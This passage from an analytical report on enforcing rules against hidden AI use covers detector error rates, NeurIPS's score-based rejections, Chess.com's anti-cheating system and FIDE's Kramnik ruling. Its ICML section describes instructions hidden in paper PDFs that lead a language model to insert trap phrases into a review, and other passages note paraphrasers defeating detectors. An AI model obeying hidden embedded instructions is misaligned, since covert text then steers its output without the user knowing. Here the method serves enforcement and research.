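Supporters also have little proof yet that redesigned assessments measure ability better. Of the 27 sources on assessment design that Ansari reviewed, 5 were empirical studies and 15 were conceptual. Individual courses have had encouraging results. USask's *Multiple Assessment Checkpoints Responding to AI* (2026) describes a University of Saskatchewan course where the failure rate fell from 21% to 5% after the instructor stopped relying heavily on one big assignment and set a series of linked tasks instead. The instructor believes students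 learned more, and they may well have, but the failure rate would also fall if the new tasks were easier, or easier to do with a chatbot. Ansari includes the paper's own design framework among the untested proposals.

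## Can hidden AI use be proved well enough to punish it?

Policing always requires an institution to prove that somebody cheated, which redesign rarely does. In the deterrence formula, policing works only if people who hide their AI use are clearly more likely to be punished (p) than honest people are (q), and both probabilities depend on the quality of the evidence. In 2026 two machine learning conferences rejected hundreds of papers over hidden AI use. NeurIPS relied on a text detector, while ICML set a trap that did not depend on writing style.

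### How a detector scores a document

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. They use a language model to estimate how likely each word is, given the words before it. The model's average surprise is called perplexity, and these detectors flag text with low perplexity because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Newer commercial detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, learn the difference from very large collections of human texts and AI counterparts. Plagiarism software can show a teacher the passage a student copied, but Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that AI detectors offer no such evidence, so nobody can check a result against anything else.

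Detectors usually score long documents in pieces. According to the NeurIPS chairs, Pangram splits a text into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any window above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. If Pangram splits a 3,000-word essay into ten windows and flags eight, the essay scores 80%.

That score does not mean that AI wrote 80% of the words, since a flagged window may also contain human sentences. Nor does it mean that the author is 80% likely to have cheated. The score also depends on the windows' size and position. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that he spliced human and AI writing together in dozens of trials and got only verdicts of 100% human or 100% AI. However, at NeurIPS, about two papers in five scored at least 50% but less than 100%.

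### Why a flag is weaker evidence than it looks

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and 100 of them break the rule. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions would flag 80 violations and 99 honest submissions. About 55% of the flagged submissions would therefore be honest.

| Authors who broke the rule | False positive rate | Offenders flagged | Honest authors flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
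|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 1% |

The base rate, the share of people checked who broke the rule, matters about as much as the detector. Making the detector ten times less likely to flag honest work cuts the share of flagged people who are innocent from 55% to 11%, and having ten times as many offenders in the pool cuts it to 10%. Chess.com says that fewer than one percent of its players cheat, which puts it among the table's low base rates, where a larger share of flagged people are innocent.

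Hidden AI use is easier to prove in some admissions offices. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that banned AI writing. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as mainly AI-written. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, the figure was 0.8%, almost certainly all false positives. If that error rate still held in 2025, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged applicants had written their essays unaided.

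An institution seldom knows its base rate in advance, but it can decide how many false accusations it will tolerate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose setting this limit first, as a "policy cap", and then comparing detectors under it. Chicago Booth's account of the proposal gives the example of flagging no more than 0.5% of human writing, and reports that the researchers want regular audits because detectors and chatbots keep changing. A cap is useful, but the share of accused authors who are innocent still depends on the base rate. In the pool with 1% offenders, a detector that met the 0.5% cap would still flag about 50 honest authors alongside 80 offenders, so 38% of the accused would be innocent.

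### How accurate detectors are now

Early AI detectors deserved their bad reputation. According to the review *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 10% of writers had used AI, about three-quarters of those it flagged would have been innocent. Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection company, launched a detector with a claimed false positive rate of 1%, and later admitted that the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

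The best detectors have improved a great deal on AI text pasted in unchanged. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open-source detector on a large collection of human and AI writing. Most of the commercial products did well. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI or AI writing for human, even on most passages shorter than 50 words. It was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap on false positives without losing its ability to catch AI text.

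*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports similar results for scientific reviewing. The researchers took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had chatbots write reviews of the same papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, while GPTZero caught 95.8% and flagged 1%. The old reviews are public, so the companies may have trained their detectors on them, and the detectors could wrongly flag other human reviews more often.

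The trouble starts when a person writes the review and asks a chatbot to tidy it, which many conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews as AI-written rather than "mixed", and GPTZero 3.4%. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, and if every reviewer had polished a genuine review this way, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 wrongful accusations. The error rate also varied with the chatbot. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by the open model Qwen, and a reviewer has no way of knowing this beforehand.

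The instructions given to the chatbot mattered even more. When the researchers didn't explicitly ask it to preserve the content, or attached the paper under review, it sometimes added new points. Under these conditions, Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI-written. A reviewer who only wanted better grammar could break a polishing-only rule without noticing. For the same reason, the researchers doubt a widely reported estimate by Pangram's makers that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Some of those reviews probably had substantial human input.

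Other tests of polished writing have gone much worse. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on letters to medical journals. Detection software classed 97% to 100% of the letters as human before ChatGPT polished them, and flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated afterward. The gap between 3% and 80% is too wide to give "polished text" a single error rate. To judge what a flag is worth, a teacher or editor needs to know which chatbot the writer used and what the writer asked it to do, but usually knows neither.

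People can evade detectors at least some of the time. Programs that paraphrase AI text reduced the detection rate of every detector in the peer-review study. These programs can also cause honest reviewers to be flagged. When the researchers ran honest reviews with permitted polishing through such a program, as a nervous reviewer might, GPTZero flagged 65.6% of them.

### Whether people can tell

Recent evidence shows that teachers have some skill at spotting AI writing, but not enough to justify punishing a student, though teachers may trust their hunches more than software. In an earlier study, published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading slipped AI-written scripts into the university's own exams, and 94% went unnoticed. That result is now out of date, because chatbots write differently and teachers have seen far more of their output.

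Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Shown one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But their answers imply that they suspected roughly a third of the human essays along with about 71% of the AI ones. At those rates, if 10% of applicants submitted AI-written essays, about four in five of the people the officers suspected would be innocent.

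Judges did far worse in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, correctly sorting 19% of texts by how much AI had contributed. Of 30 texts written entirely by people, they judged 12 to be a mixture and 13 to be AI-written. The sample was small, and the sorting was harder than a yes-or-no judgment.

A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a paper contains hidden AI use. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, the political scientist Kevin Munger (2026) describes receiving three largely AI-generated papers to review within two months, all from journals that required disclosure. Munger's reason for being sure is "I can tell". That may well be right about all three, but the admissions officers' results suggest that an editor shouldn't reject a paper for misconduct because a reviewer feels sure.

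### Who gets wrongly accused

Many people believe that AI detectors discriminate against those who write in a second language. The belief goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) summarises and revisits. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English test essays by Chinese students, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays. The proposed explanation was that writers with a limited vocabulary produce predictable text, which detectors based on perplexity mistake for a chatbot's.

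Al Ali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Czech and did not find it. Learners' essays there had higher perplexity than native pupils' essays, because language models assign low probability to misspelt words and Czech grammar gives learners many chances to make mistakes. None of the three kinds of detector they tested was systematically biased against non-native writers. But one of them, a simple detector the researchers had trained on published books and journalism, wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, which suggests that a detector that works on one kind of writing may fail badly on another.

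The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's first language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT and sent to an editing service. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, while four others flagged nearly all of them and would be useless for any group of writers. Professional editing by a native speaker cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no native writers for comparison and did not test commercial detectors. The best evidence on those comes from Isley and colleagues, who found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones.

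So the 61.3% figure is out of date for at least one leading detector on admissions essays, but it is still a fair warning about weak detectors. Evidence for other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley used about 60,000 Reddit posts to test whether detectors flag autistic writers more often. A detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from the forum they posted in.

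Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. Some of the teenagers may have been lying, and some teachers may have acted on suspicion without using detection software, but the racial gap would be just as troubling. By 2024, two-thirds of American teachers in another survey were using detectors regularly.

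Over a whole degree, small error rates add up. A student who writes 40 essays without AI has a 33% chance of at least one false flag from a detector with a 1% false positive rate, if the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 4%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. If so, fewer students get falsely flagged, but those students get flagged repeatedly, and the university sees each new flag as further proof.

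Many large American and British universities now caution staff against relying on detectors, and some universities have gone further, as Curtin did when it switched off Turnitin's detector. This caution was justified at first, but the best detectors are now accurate enough on unedited text that a university making the same decision today would need another reason. It could cite their weaker accuracy on polished text, the lack of evidence that an accused student could rebut, or the number of essays it would have to scan.

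### NeurIPS 2026: rejecting papers on a detector's score

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track ran Pangram on 969 submissions. With the default windows, 28.2% scored 100%, and 42.7% scored 90% or more. To check for false positives, the chairs also ran it on 159 papers from the 2022 FAccT conference, which published papers in a similar style and took place before ChatGPT's release. None scored even 50%. This is reassuring, but a detector that gave 1% of honest papers a score of 50% or more would still pass this check about one time in five. The 2022 papers also could not include prose polished with ChatGPT, which the 2026 rules allowed.

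The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could cause a whole 300-word window to be flagged, so they cut the windows to about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%.

Part of that fall happened because smaller windows missed some papers written entirely by AI. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with default windows, but only seven reached 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. If 100-word windows catch about seven in ten such papers, and 42.7% of the pool had been wholly AI-written, about 30% would still have scored 90% or more. Only 12.7% did, so many of the papers in that 42.7% were probably mixtures of human and AI writing. The smaller windows therefore protected authors but let some offenders through.

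The chairs then tested permitted and forbidden uses on ten passages from the FAccT papers. GPT-5.5 edited or rewrote each passage, with changes ranging from correcting the spelling to composing the whole passage from a single sentence. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted edits. It also did not flag passages in which AI had written the last fifth or less. But a detector that wrongly flags one polished passage in twenty would make no mistakes on ten such passages about 60% of the time. The chairs acknowledged that the sample was small and also relied on high thresholds and other evidence.

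| Score with 100-word windows | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one above this score, or an author had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could document their work |

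The first three rows make up the 178 desk rejections (rejections before review), or 18.4% of submissions, which authors normally could not appeal. The 123 papers in the last row are 12.7% of submissions. By coincidence, the share that scored 90% or more is also 12.7%.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* discusses these rejections. Its 3% error rate for polished reviews applies roughly to a single window. If errors in different windows were independent, a merely polished paper would almost never have half its windows flagged, so the study does not contradict the chairs' decisions. But the errors may not be independent, because an author's habitual style that causes an error in one window may cause errors in most of them. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

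The same weakness affects the second row of the table. Several solo papers in one year may be a sign of mass production. But if a detector misreads somebody's style in one paper, it will probably do so in another, so an earlier rejection based on the same detector adds less evidence than it seems to. Counting that rejection can also harm a co-author who had nothing to do with the earlier paper. The 22 cases in the third row have better support, at least where authors had stated that they used no AI, because the chairs could compare that statement with the score. An author who left the declaration blank may have been careless.

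The high base rate of violations is the chairs' best defence. Suppose 800 of the papers complied with the rule and Pangram wrongly gave 1% of them a score high enough for rejection. Eight of the 178 rejections would then be wrong, and more than nine in ten would still be right. The chairs cite audits that put the error rate under 0.1%, at which the expected number of wrongful rejections would be less than one. Any author wrongly rejected had no ordinary way to be heard.

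### ICML 2026: a trap that honest reviewers cannot trigger

ICML's organisers wanted to find reviewers who had agreed to use no AI and then used it. Agarwal and colleagues hid instructions in the submitted PDFs instead of using a text detector. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in its PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

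The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Somebody read each one to check that the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden instruction. The organisers then deleted the reviews. ICML expects authors to review in return for having their work reviewed, so the organisers also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose designated reviewer was one of the offenders. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

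False positives are so rare because the organisers chose the phrases by lottery. Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that the organisers drew two of those ten for that particular paper is

(10 / 170,000) × (9 / 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion.

Across roughly 80,000 reviews, the expected number of false matches is about 0.0002. A reviewer's vocabulary or first language hardly affects this, because nobody can write in a style that resembles a random draw. Even if only one reviewer in ten thousand had cheated, nearly every match would be true.

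The method also fits the rule the reviewers had accepted. A match shows that a language model processed the paper and that its output ended up in the review, which they had agreed to avoid.

The organisers conceded that the trap catches mainly careless people. Most of the models they tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 506 caught are a minimum, and nobody knows how many others there were.

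NeurIPS hid instructions in papers under review for its 2026 conference to catch AI-written reviews, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who thinks that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. Auer at first rejected one paper because converting it to Word revealed the instructions and he thought its authors had planted them. The organisers have told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asks might do so anyway.

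One phrase that NeurIPS reviewers found was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, saw the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS treated a match with a fixed set of ordinary phrases as proof, ICML's calculation would not apply. The NeurIPS organisers declined to give details and may have had further safeguards.

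Nihar Shah, who oversaw scientific integrity at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the conference's trap. Reviewers have less to complain about when they chose the rule themselves. The remaining objection is that rejecting a reviewer's paper often punishes co-authors who never saw the offending review.

### What the accused can show

For the 123 NeurIPS papers open to appeal, authors had until 15 June to send a link to an online version with its edit history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final submission. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

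Asking for a draft history suits the chairs' rule, because the history separates an author who had a chatbot rephrase finished arguments from one who had it supply them. It is much weaker as proof of guilt. An honest author who writes offline or saves over old drafts has no history to send, and the policy that the chairs reproduce did not ask authors to keep one. A history can also be faked, as the case of Mills's student suggests. A detailed history counts in an author's favour, but a missing one should count for little unless the institution asked for it in advance.

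Asking people about their work is another option. Shah tried it in August 2026 as an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). He took ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk to him first. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one missed the appointment. He spoke to authors from the other seven papers, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. For three of those papers, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol stood for. All ten papers were rejected.

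Shah had picked papers that already looked bad, so his trial doesn't show how often honest authors would fail an interview, and some people explain their work poorly under pressure or in a second language. Failing also doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, because a careless co-author or someone who used a human ghostwriter could fail too. But a journal may not need that proof, since an author who cannot say what a paper claims cannot take responsibility for it, however it was written.

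### What evidence would justify punishment

The method used for the table of flags can also combine separate pieces of evidence. If 1% of authors break the rule, the odds that a given author did so are 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio between how often offenders produce it and how often honest people do. A flag from a detector that catches 80% of offenders and 1% of honest authors multiplies the odds by 80, to 80 to 99, a probability of 45%. Suppose that 60% of offenders and 5% of honest people then fail an interview about their work. Failing it multiplies the odds by 12, to about 10 to 1, so about one in eleven of the people punished would still be innocent. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of honest authors, about one in a hundred would be.

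The interview figures are invented because nobody has measured them, and the multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. A student with limited English might be more likely both to be flagged by a weak detector and to do badly in an interview. An institution that treats those two results as independent will be more certain than it should be.

A planted phrase like ICML's is strong enough evidence to justify a severe penalty on its own, provided that the phrases are random, somebody reads the match in context, and the accused had agreed to the rule. A detector's score is not enough on its own, even from the best product, if offenders are rare or the rule allows polishing. A very high score can justify a severe penalty if the institution has tested the detector on honest work of the same kind and there is supporting evidence that doesn't depend on writing style, such as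 a false declaration. The accused should also be able to respond before the penalty takes effect, which 178 NeurIPS papers' authors ordinarily could not do.

Weaker evidence can still support milder action, such as the conversations Mills has with students whose essays the software flags. In all three of Munger's cases, the journals declined to act on the missing or incomplete disclosures, and Munger now wants editors to reject bad AI-written articles for their poor quality. Editors could do this without proving who wrote an article, but someone would still have to read it closely enough to judge its quality.

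## Does enforcement change what people do?

Good evidence lets an institution punish the people it catches. A policy deters other people only if they notice it and change their behavior, which is much harder to observe. If a university proves fewer cases this year than last, its students may have stopped using AI secretly or become better at hiding it. The most useful evidence on deterrence comes from institutions that changed their rules and kept measuring in the same way.

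### A ban on AI in peer review

In 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes medical journals, prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, two AACR staff members, Evanko and Di Natale, ran an AI detector over 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments that ten of the journals received from 2021 to 2024.

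Because the collection starts well before ChatGPT, the researchers could count the detector's false positives. In text from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, it flagged 0.22% of abstracts, 0.07% of methods sections and 0.03% of reviewer comments (4 of 12,908). At the rate for reviewer comments, it would wrongly flag about two of the 7,211 comments that reviewers sent in 2024. It flagged 348, or 4.8%, so nearly all of them probably contained AI text. The detector could not distinguish comments written by a chatbot from those a chatbot had translated or tidied, but the ban covered all three uses.

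After the ban took effect, the number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but it is 26%. Even if the ban had changed nothing and reviewers had sent the same number of comments in both periods, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. But detections had been climbing since early 2023, so without the ban the count would probably have passed 46, and the true effect may have been larger than 26%.

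Whatever the effect was, it did not last. Detections began rising again, and the 348 in 2024 average 87 a quarter, almost twice the number just before the ban. Evanko and Di Natale mention no penalty for reviewers who ignored the ban, so their data show the effect of an announcement alone. More than half of the master's applicants whom Isley and colleagues studied submitted essays that GPTZero flagged, despite a ban. ICML rejected papers by reviewers caught in its trap, so repeating the check next year would better test the effect of real penalties.

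Authors used AI far more than reviewers did. In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. Although all ten journals belong to the same publisher, the share of abstracts flagged ranged from 12–15% at three of them to 28–33% at two others. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, which suggests that many of the others wanted help with their English, a need that the threat of punishment would not remove.

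Editors also rejected manuscripts with AI text substantially more often than those without it before sending them to peer review, wherever the authors worked. If those manuscripts were simply worse, the editors were already doing what Munger recommends.

### What people declare when asked

The JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals, has required every author and reviewer to answer questions about AI use since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts that 13 of its journals received between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2,257 of them, or 2.7%. Half of those authors gave language and editing as a reason, and 8.2% mentioned generating or drafting content.

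Asking authors directly seems to produce more declarations than a rule in the author guidelines. He and Bu found disclosures in about 0.1% of published papers, so the JAMA rate is about 27 times higher, though it comes from submission forms in a single field. It is still well below the 23% of cancer abstracts that AACR's detector flagged in 2024. If authors at the two publishers used AI equally often, only about one in eight or nine JAMA authors who used it declared it.

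The monthly disclosure rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Authors may have become more honest, but AI use was also growing quickly, and the rate would have risen similarly if the same small fraction of users had kept disclosing it.

Mandatory disclosure alone cannot explain how much AI use people admit. ICLR's section on AI use is also mandatory, yet no author in Leysen and colleagues' sample claimed to have worked without AI. Machine learning researchers probably expect their reviewers to use AI too, so they risk less of their reputation by declaring it. A medical researcher may reasonably fear that an editor will think less of a paper that declares AI use.

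Reviewers declared AI use even less often. The highest rates at individual JAMA journals were 0.9% and 0.8%, and Perlis and colleagues suggest that reviewers did not disclose it because the journals' guidance forbade AI use. A reviewer who had used AI could either admit to breaking the rule or deny it with a small risk of discovery. Journals that ban a practice will learn little about how common it is by asking people to report it.

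### How a chess site finds engine users

Online chess has the longest record of policing hidden assistance. A chess engine can score every legal move in a position, so a site can measure how often a player chose the top-scoring move in a finished game and how much worse their other moves were. It can then compare these figures with the usual results of honest players of the same strength.

Suppose that honest players with a certain rating choose the engine's top move 55% of the time when they have a real choice. By luck alone, such a player would choose it on at least 75 of 100 such moves about once in 35,000 attempts. Chess.com analyses about 20 million games a day. If three games supply 100 such moves per player, that makes roughly 13 million runs a day, and a few hundred honest players would reach 75 by chance. A site therefore needs a much stricter threshold, a longer run of games or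 evidence of another kind.

Chess.com combines more than 100 gameplay factors to detect cheating and keeps the details secret so that cheaters can't use them to avoid detection. Most of its account closures are automatic. Strong players are harder to judge because an honest grandmaster already agrees with the engine on many moves, and one who cheats may need help with only one or two moves to win a game.

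*Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025) describes how the site handles suspected cheating by players who hold an official title, such as grandmaster. Eight analysts, who are titled players, statisticians or both, look through reports on these players' games. If one of them thinks a case is strong enough, others review it, and for the most prominent cases the committee hears the best arguments on each side. The site closes the account only if the reviewers unanimously agree that the player cheated. Otherwise the player keeps the account, although the committee may watch them in later events.

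This procedure gives an accused player more protection than the NeurIPS authors had, but outsiders cannot check the evidence. Chess.com has let a Harvard statistician examine its algorithms, and the US chess federation endorsed its methods after a review, but those checks date from 2016 and 2020.

### What the closure figures can show

In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com closed about 105,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, which also cover offences such as losing on purpose to face weaker opponents. Monthly closures rose to 123,000 in August 2025 (Rozovsky, 2025, *Fair Play Update*) and 152,000 in January 2026 (*Fair Play Update*, 2026). They peaked at 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*), then fell to 148,623 in June (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026).

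These numbers do not show that cheating became more common, because Chess.com gained about 800,000 monthly players in January 2026, and in summer 2025 it had improved its detection of people who cheat soon after opening an account. The share of active users whose accounts it closed is a better measure, and it also rose, from 0.48% in December 2025 to 0.52% in January 2026. *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, by TarjeiJS, puts the share at 0.3% in mid-2025. But Chess.com may have changed how it counts active users, because these percentages imply that it had more of them in mid-2025 than in December, while it describes its user base as growing.

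The site closes the accounts of many cheats, but this has not visibly reduced the number of people it catches. Some ordinary players may have little to lose, since no money depends on their games and they can try to open another account.

Chess.com also reports that it granted 0.2%, or roughly 56, of the about 28,000 appeals it reviewed in the first quarter of 2025. It closed 314,000 accounts in the same period. The company offers the appeal figures as context for its claim that wrongful closures are very rare, but they are weak evidence for it. The division that investigates players also decides their appeals, so the rate would be low whether the original decisions were nearly always right or the staff seldom changed their minds. Fewer than one in ten players whose accounts were closed appealed. Some of the others had no case, but an innocent child with a new account might also have given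 up.

### Prize events before and after compulsory monitoring

Players have more reason to cheat in Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com event where titled players compete for cash prizes. In July 2024 the company's Fair Play Team published *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday*, an attempt to measure how many players cheat without identifying them. The team built a model that predicts the chance of a win, draw or loss from the players' ratings and other information. They used it to simulate each event thousands of times and found the range that covered about 95% of each player's simulated scores. Anyone whose actual score was above that range was counted as overperforming.

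A few honest players will overperform by luck in any large event, so the team subtracted the number they expected to do so. In one event in July 2023, 8 of 438 players overperformed, 3 more than expected, which gave an estimated cheating rate of 0.68%. Luck alone produced 8 or more in 17% of the simulations, so a single event is weak evidence. The team repeated the calculation for events from November 2020 to March 2024, and the estimated rate was below 2% in 99% of them.

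The method misses many cheats. In the year to March 2024, Chess.com closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who had overperformed at least once, and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never had. That is about 24 players in the first group and 26 in the second, so roughly half of the people the company caught cheating in Titled Tuesday had never scored suspiciously well over a whole event. Someone who consults an engine in a single game may still finish with an ordinary score, while someone who cheats every week gains a higher rating, so the model predicts the high scores. Pooling 10 or 20 events at a time partly addressed the first problem. It raised the estimates, but they mostly stayed below 2% and are probably closer to a minimum than to the true rate.

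Chess.com tried to make cheating in prize events less attractive. Alongside the 2024 report, it announced that it would publicly mark the closed accounts of titled players who cheated in these events, according to TarjeiJS, in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*. Until then, it had nearly always closed titled players' accounts privately. The new penalty was heavier, but the number of titled players caught did not fall. Chess.com closed 34 titled accounts in the first quarter of 2025, about 11 a month, and 20 in May 2026. More reviewing may explain the increase.

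The second step had a clearer effect. In September 2025 Chess.com required everyone in Titled Tuesday and many other prize events to use Proctor, a program that records them through two cameras, listens to the room and shows staff which applications are running. Before that, staff had watched only some players, on Zoom. Korley's *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (2025) reports that closures for cheating in prize events then fell by half, and that seven of the closures since June had come from events without Proctor. The site closed six accounts for offences it saw through Proctor, mostly impersonating another player or taking advice from someone nearby. The only engine user it caught on Proctor had cheated before the program became compulsory.

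A fall in detected cheating could mean that players had found ways to hide from the cameras. Korley gives one good reason to doubt this. Chess.com still checks results statistically, and a player with a concealed device would still play improbably well, yet such unexplained performances had nearly vanished from prize events. The evidence would be stronger if Chess.com repeated its 2024 calculation for events since September 2025. The company has an interest in reporting success, and the numbers of closures are small.

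Some of the cheating may also have moved to casual games. In September 2025, the first month of compulsory monitoring, the site closed the accounts of 24 titled players, most of whom had cheated in casual games, according to Rozovsky's update for that month. In November, all but a couple of the 16 had done so, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2025). Korley attributes this to staff having more time to review casual games. Both explanations could be right, and either way the company is better off, because nobody loses prize money in a casual game.

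Proctor is partly a redesign as well as a form of policing, because it makes an unsupervised contest supervised. Video of someone breaking a rule is also unlikely to incriminate an honest player. The incentive to cheat in Titled Tuesday has since grown, because Chess.com nearly tripled the prize fund to $10,000 in spring 2026.

### Accusing players in public

Enforcement also affects people who have not cheated. Players who know that some opponents use engines may begin to suspect the rest, and they can accuse someone on social media without going through a committee. The most prominent example is the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who from September 2023 posted statistics about named players under the name "Cheating Tuesdays", often inviting readers to draw their own conclusions.

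In July 2026, a three-member chamber of the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, unanimously found grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik guilty of bullying (*Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*). A majority also found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. The chamber banned him from FIDE competitions for two years, suspending the second year on condition that he commits no further breach, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community.

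The decision describes how suspicion affected two grandmasters. David Navara reported panic attacks, trouble sleeping and concentrating, a 68-point fall in one of his ratings and acute suicidal thoughts. Friends of Daniel Naroditsky, who died in 2025 aged 29, said he had lost weight from stress and become obsessed with proving his innocence. FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which brought one of the two complaints, did not claim that the accusations caused his death. An expert it consulted had found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

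Kramnik replied that he had published statistics and asked for investigations, and had accused nobody. The chamber's chair agreed with him on that point and dissented from several of the findings. The chamber declined to call Kramnik's method unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it. The majority thought that even an analysis good enough to justify a private inquiry would not justify a public accusation, since FIDE has confidential procedures for reporting suspicions. Brown (2026) reports in *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* that Kramnik told the Associated Press he would appeal. Life.ru reports in *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026) that he took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

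No institution punished Navara for cheating, yet he suffered more than many people whom institutions do punish. The penalty F in the deterrence formula therefore has to include lost reputation, and the risk q to honest people has to include accusations by rivals. The chamber noted that those responsible for the other anti-cheating systems do not use them to publish data on named individuals. Universities and conferences could likewise refrain from publishing named individuals' detector scores.

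### How a detector can increase AI use

In the deterrence formula, only people who use AI secretly spend effort hiding it. But honest writers whose prose resembles a chatbot's may also spend time disguising their style. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model this situation mathematically and prove that a detector can lead some people to use AI more.

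In the model, a writer chooses what share of the work, α, to give to an AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The draft is then a blend of what the writer would have produced alone and what the AI would have produced. The writer can also edit the draft before submitting it. The detector measures a single feature, such as the number of stock chatbot phrases, and flags any text that has more of it than a threshold allows. The writer's payoff is

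quality − β (if flagged) − γ(1 − α) − cost of editing,

where β is the penalty and γ is the extra effort of doing the whole task without AI. Quality depends on the feature the detector measures and on others it ignores, such as how interesting the arguments are.

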